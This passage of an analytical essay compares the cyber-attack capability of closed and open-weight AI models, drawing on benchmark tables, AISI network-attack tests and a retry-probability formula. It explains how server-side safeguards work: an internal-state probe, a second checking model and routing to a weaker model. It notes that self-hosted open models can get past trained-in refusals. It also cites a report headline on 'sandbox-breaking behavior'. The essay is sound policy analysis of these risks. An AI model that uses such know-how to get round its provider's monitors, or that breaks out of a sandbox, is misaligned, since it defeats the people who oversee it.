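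The comparison with Mythos 5 gives more reason to think that cyber capability may be separable from general programming ability. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On one programming benchmark, Opus 5 came within half a percentage point of the best score by Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and on another it beat Fable 5. So models about equally good at programming can differ considerably in how often they build a working exploit.

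But Mythos 5 is a different model from Opus 5, and Anthropic launched it at twice the price, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of training on cyber tasks. Anthropic says Mythos 5's predecessor had become good at exploits without explicit training, so a lack of cyber practice may not be what held Opus 5 back.

The gap also disappeared in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which Anthropic reproduces in the system card. AISI had an early version of Opus 5 attempt attacks on simulated networks from beginning to end. On one company network, it completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. AISI judged Opus 5 and the Mythos models similarly able to attack a small,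 weakly secured company network once they were inside it.

These percentages, from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, also allow a comparison of the two skills in later models. The programming scores in the first and last columns are for the Fable versions, which have safeguards, and the cyber scores are for the Mythos versions. Opus 5.5 took the cyber tests without safeguards.

| Test | Fable or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
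|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding 1,829 published flaws) | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The three models rank in the same order on all four tests. This is what we would expect if cyber skill depends on programming ability, but three models from one company are weak evidence, and the figures don't separate general progress from any cyber training the models had. The middle column still matters in practice because Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, outperformed Mythos 5.1, a model that Anthropic gave only to vetted organizations.

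### Why a multiple-choice score says little about attacks

Some of the methods for removing knowledge did work on cyber. REX and GRAM both separated part of what a model learns from text about security. But REX was tested on WMDP questions and GRAM on text prediction, and neither test requires the model to attack anything.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has n steps, and on each one the model has a chance p of succeeding at a single try. If it can tell when a step has failed and can try up to r times, its chance of completing the attack is

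P = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each try at a step has a 50% chance of success. A model that gets one try per step completes about one attack in four billion. With up to five tries per step, it completes 36% of them. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from noticing failures and trying again.

These numbers are only an illustration. Real steps vary in difficulty, a model that fails once for lack of knowledge may fail every time, and a defender may notice the failed attempts. But software often gives quick, clear feedback, such as a crash, whereas a multiple-choice question gives none and allows only one try. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an automatic checker can confirm each crash.

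A model with a lower WMDP score may therefore have lost only facts that it can look up or discover by experiment. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, first by questioning models in a chat, then with self-contained hacking puzzles, and then with simulated multi-stage attacks.

To show that it had withheld cyber skill, a developer would need a model that did much worse on tests like these, even after retraining, but about as well as before on ordinary programming. When OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss to improve its cyber skill, the model still scored below o3, which shows how much general ability matters.

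### One model with two levels of access

Companies that keep their weights private can limit a model's cyber capability without removing it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a single model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but on some topics the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

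Anthropic kept this arrangement in later versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) presents the two as one underlying model, and organizations must apply for the Mythos version. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk tasks such as generating exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). OpenAI also seems to have a separate cyber version. Anthropic's table of competitors' results lists the cybersecurity score under "GPT-6 Cyber" and the other OpenAI scores under GPT-6 Astra.

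The system card for Opus 5 explains how Anthropic enforces such limits. A probe monitors the model's internal state during every conversation. If it detects signs of a harmful cyber request, a separate language model checks the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Opus 5 may search source code for flaws, which helps programmers secure their own work, but not compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to search. Anthropic can remove some of these blocks for approved security teams.

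Anthropic can also move the boundary after seeing how people use the model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims the new safeguards are just as robust.

The probe, the second model, the rule that sends a request to Opus 4.8 and the checks on who is asking all run on Anthropic's servers, so none of them would protect a model whose weights were public. The Fable and Mythos versions have the same parameters, so publishing Fable 5.2 would also publish Mythos 5.2.

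A developer can train refusals into the weights, but this only suppresses the skill, and the suppression doesn't last. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, states in its assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. They may hardly need to, because when AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused tasks only occasionally, and the testers then asked again.

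### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

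The estimate combines two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 at every difficulty level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test is a simulated network. The one AISI describes in most detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models even when it came out.

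AISI can't tell from these runs whether the open models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, better general training would improve their attacks without anyone teaching them more about security. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on and none has defenders responding to the attack.

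The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts partly make up for a lower chance of success, unless the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI warns that the lag of four to seven months doesn't predict when open models will match the jump it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That lag would put the date between August and November, but a later test by AISI and CAISI suggested that open models were not that close. They evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.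 Its safeguards did not prevent it from helping with exploits or attacks.

Meta returned to open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model, meaning that the larger model was used to train it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents it as a model for running software agents on a user's own hardware, under a licence that allows almost any use. It scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects, and 51.7% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

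These scores are the selling point of the release, and the abilities they measure are also useful for finding and testing security flaws. The scores don't show how well Muse Glimmer would do in an attack, and the benchmarks that Hugging Face lists include no test of cyber capability. The two safety tests on that list measure whether the model leaks personal information and whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page.

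Retraining the model takes modest equipment. According to Hugging Face, training a low-rank adapter in practice requires at least one 80-gigabyte H100 processor, and training all the parameters requires at least eight. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

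### What open models offer defenders

If cyber skill comes with programming ability, a developer that withholds it also keeps it from people who defend software. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, and compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to make it crash. Attackers did use early fuzzers to find flaws, as people had feared, but fuzzers are now a standard way to protect open-source software.

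Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has had a similar experience with the Claude models. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round of testing in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Defenders also have an advantage over attackers because they can fix a flaw before they ship the program.

Mozilla could do this with a closed model because Anthropic worked with Mozilla. Other defenders may not get access, or may not accept the conditions. Mythos models keep users' data for 30 days by default so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, which is a drawback for a company whose unreleased code contains unpatched flaws. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period, and later that export controls had been lifted and some US organizations had access again. AISI counts private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with the assurance that a provider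 can't change or withdraw the model.

These are good reasons to have capable open models, but timing remains a problem because finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws Mythos Preview found, partly because people had to check the reports before passing them on. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Even after a patch exists, many computers go without it for some time, and an attacker can use a model to turn the known flaw into an exploit.

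Anthropic allows Opus 5 to search for flaws but restricts exploit-building. This preserves a good part of the defensive value, though defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The same division would be attractive for an open release if a developer could make it in the weights, but Opus 5 wrote 131 working exploits for Firefox without having trained on cyber tasks.

AISI points out that the lag between closed and open models currently gives defenders some months to prepare. Only those with access to the best closed models can make full use of that time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces wider access for vetted teams and $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, which should help some of the others. But a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program and isn't covered by these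 schemes may first get a model this strong when its weights become public, the same day attackers do.
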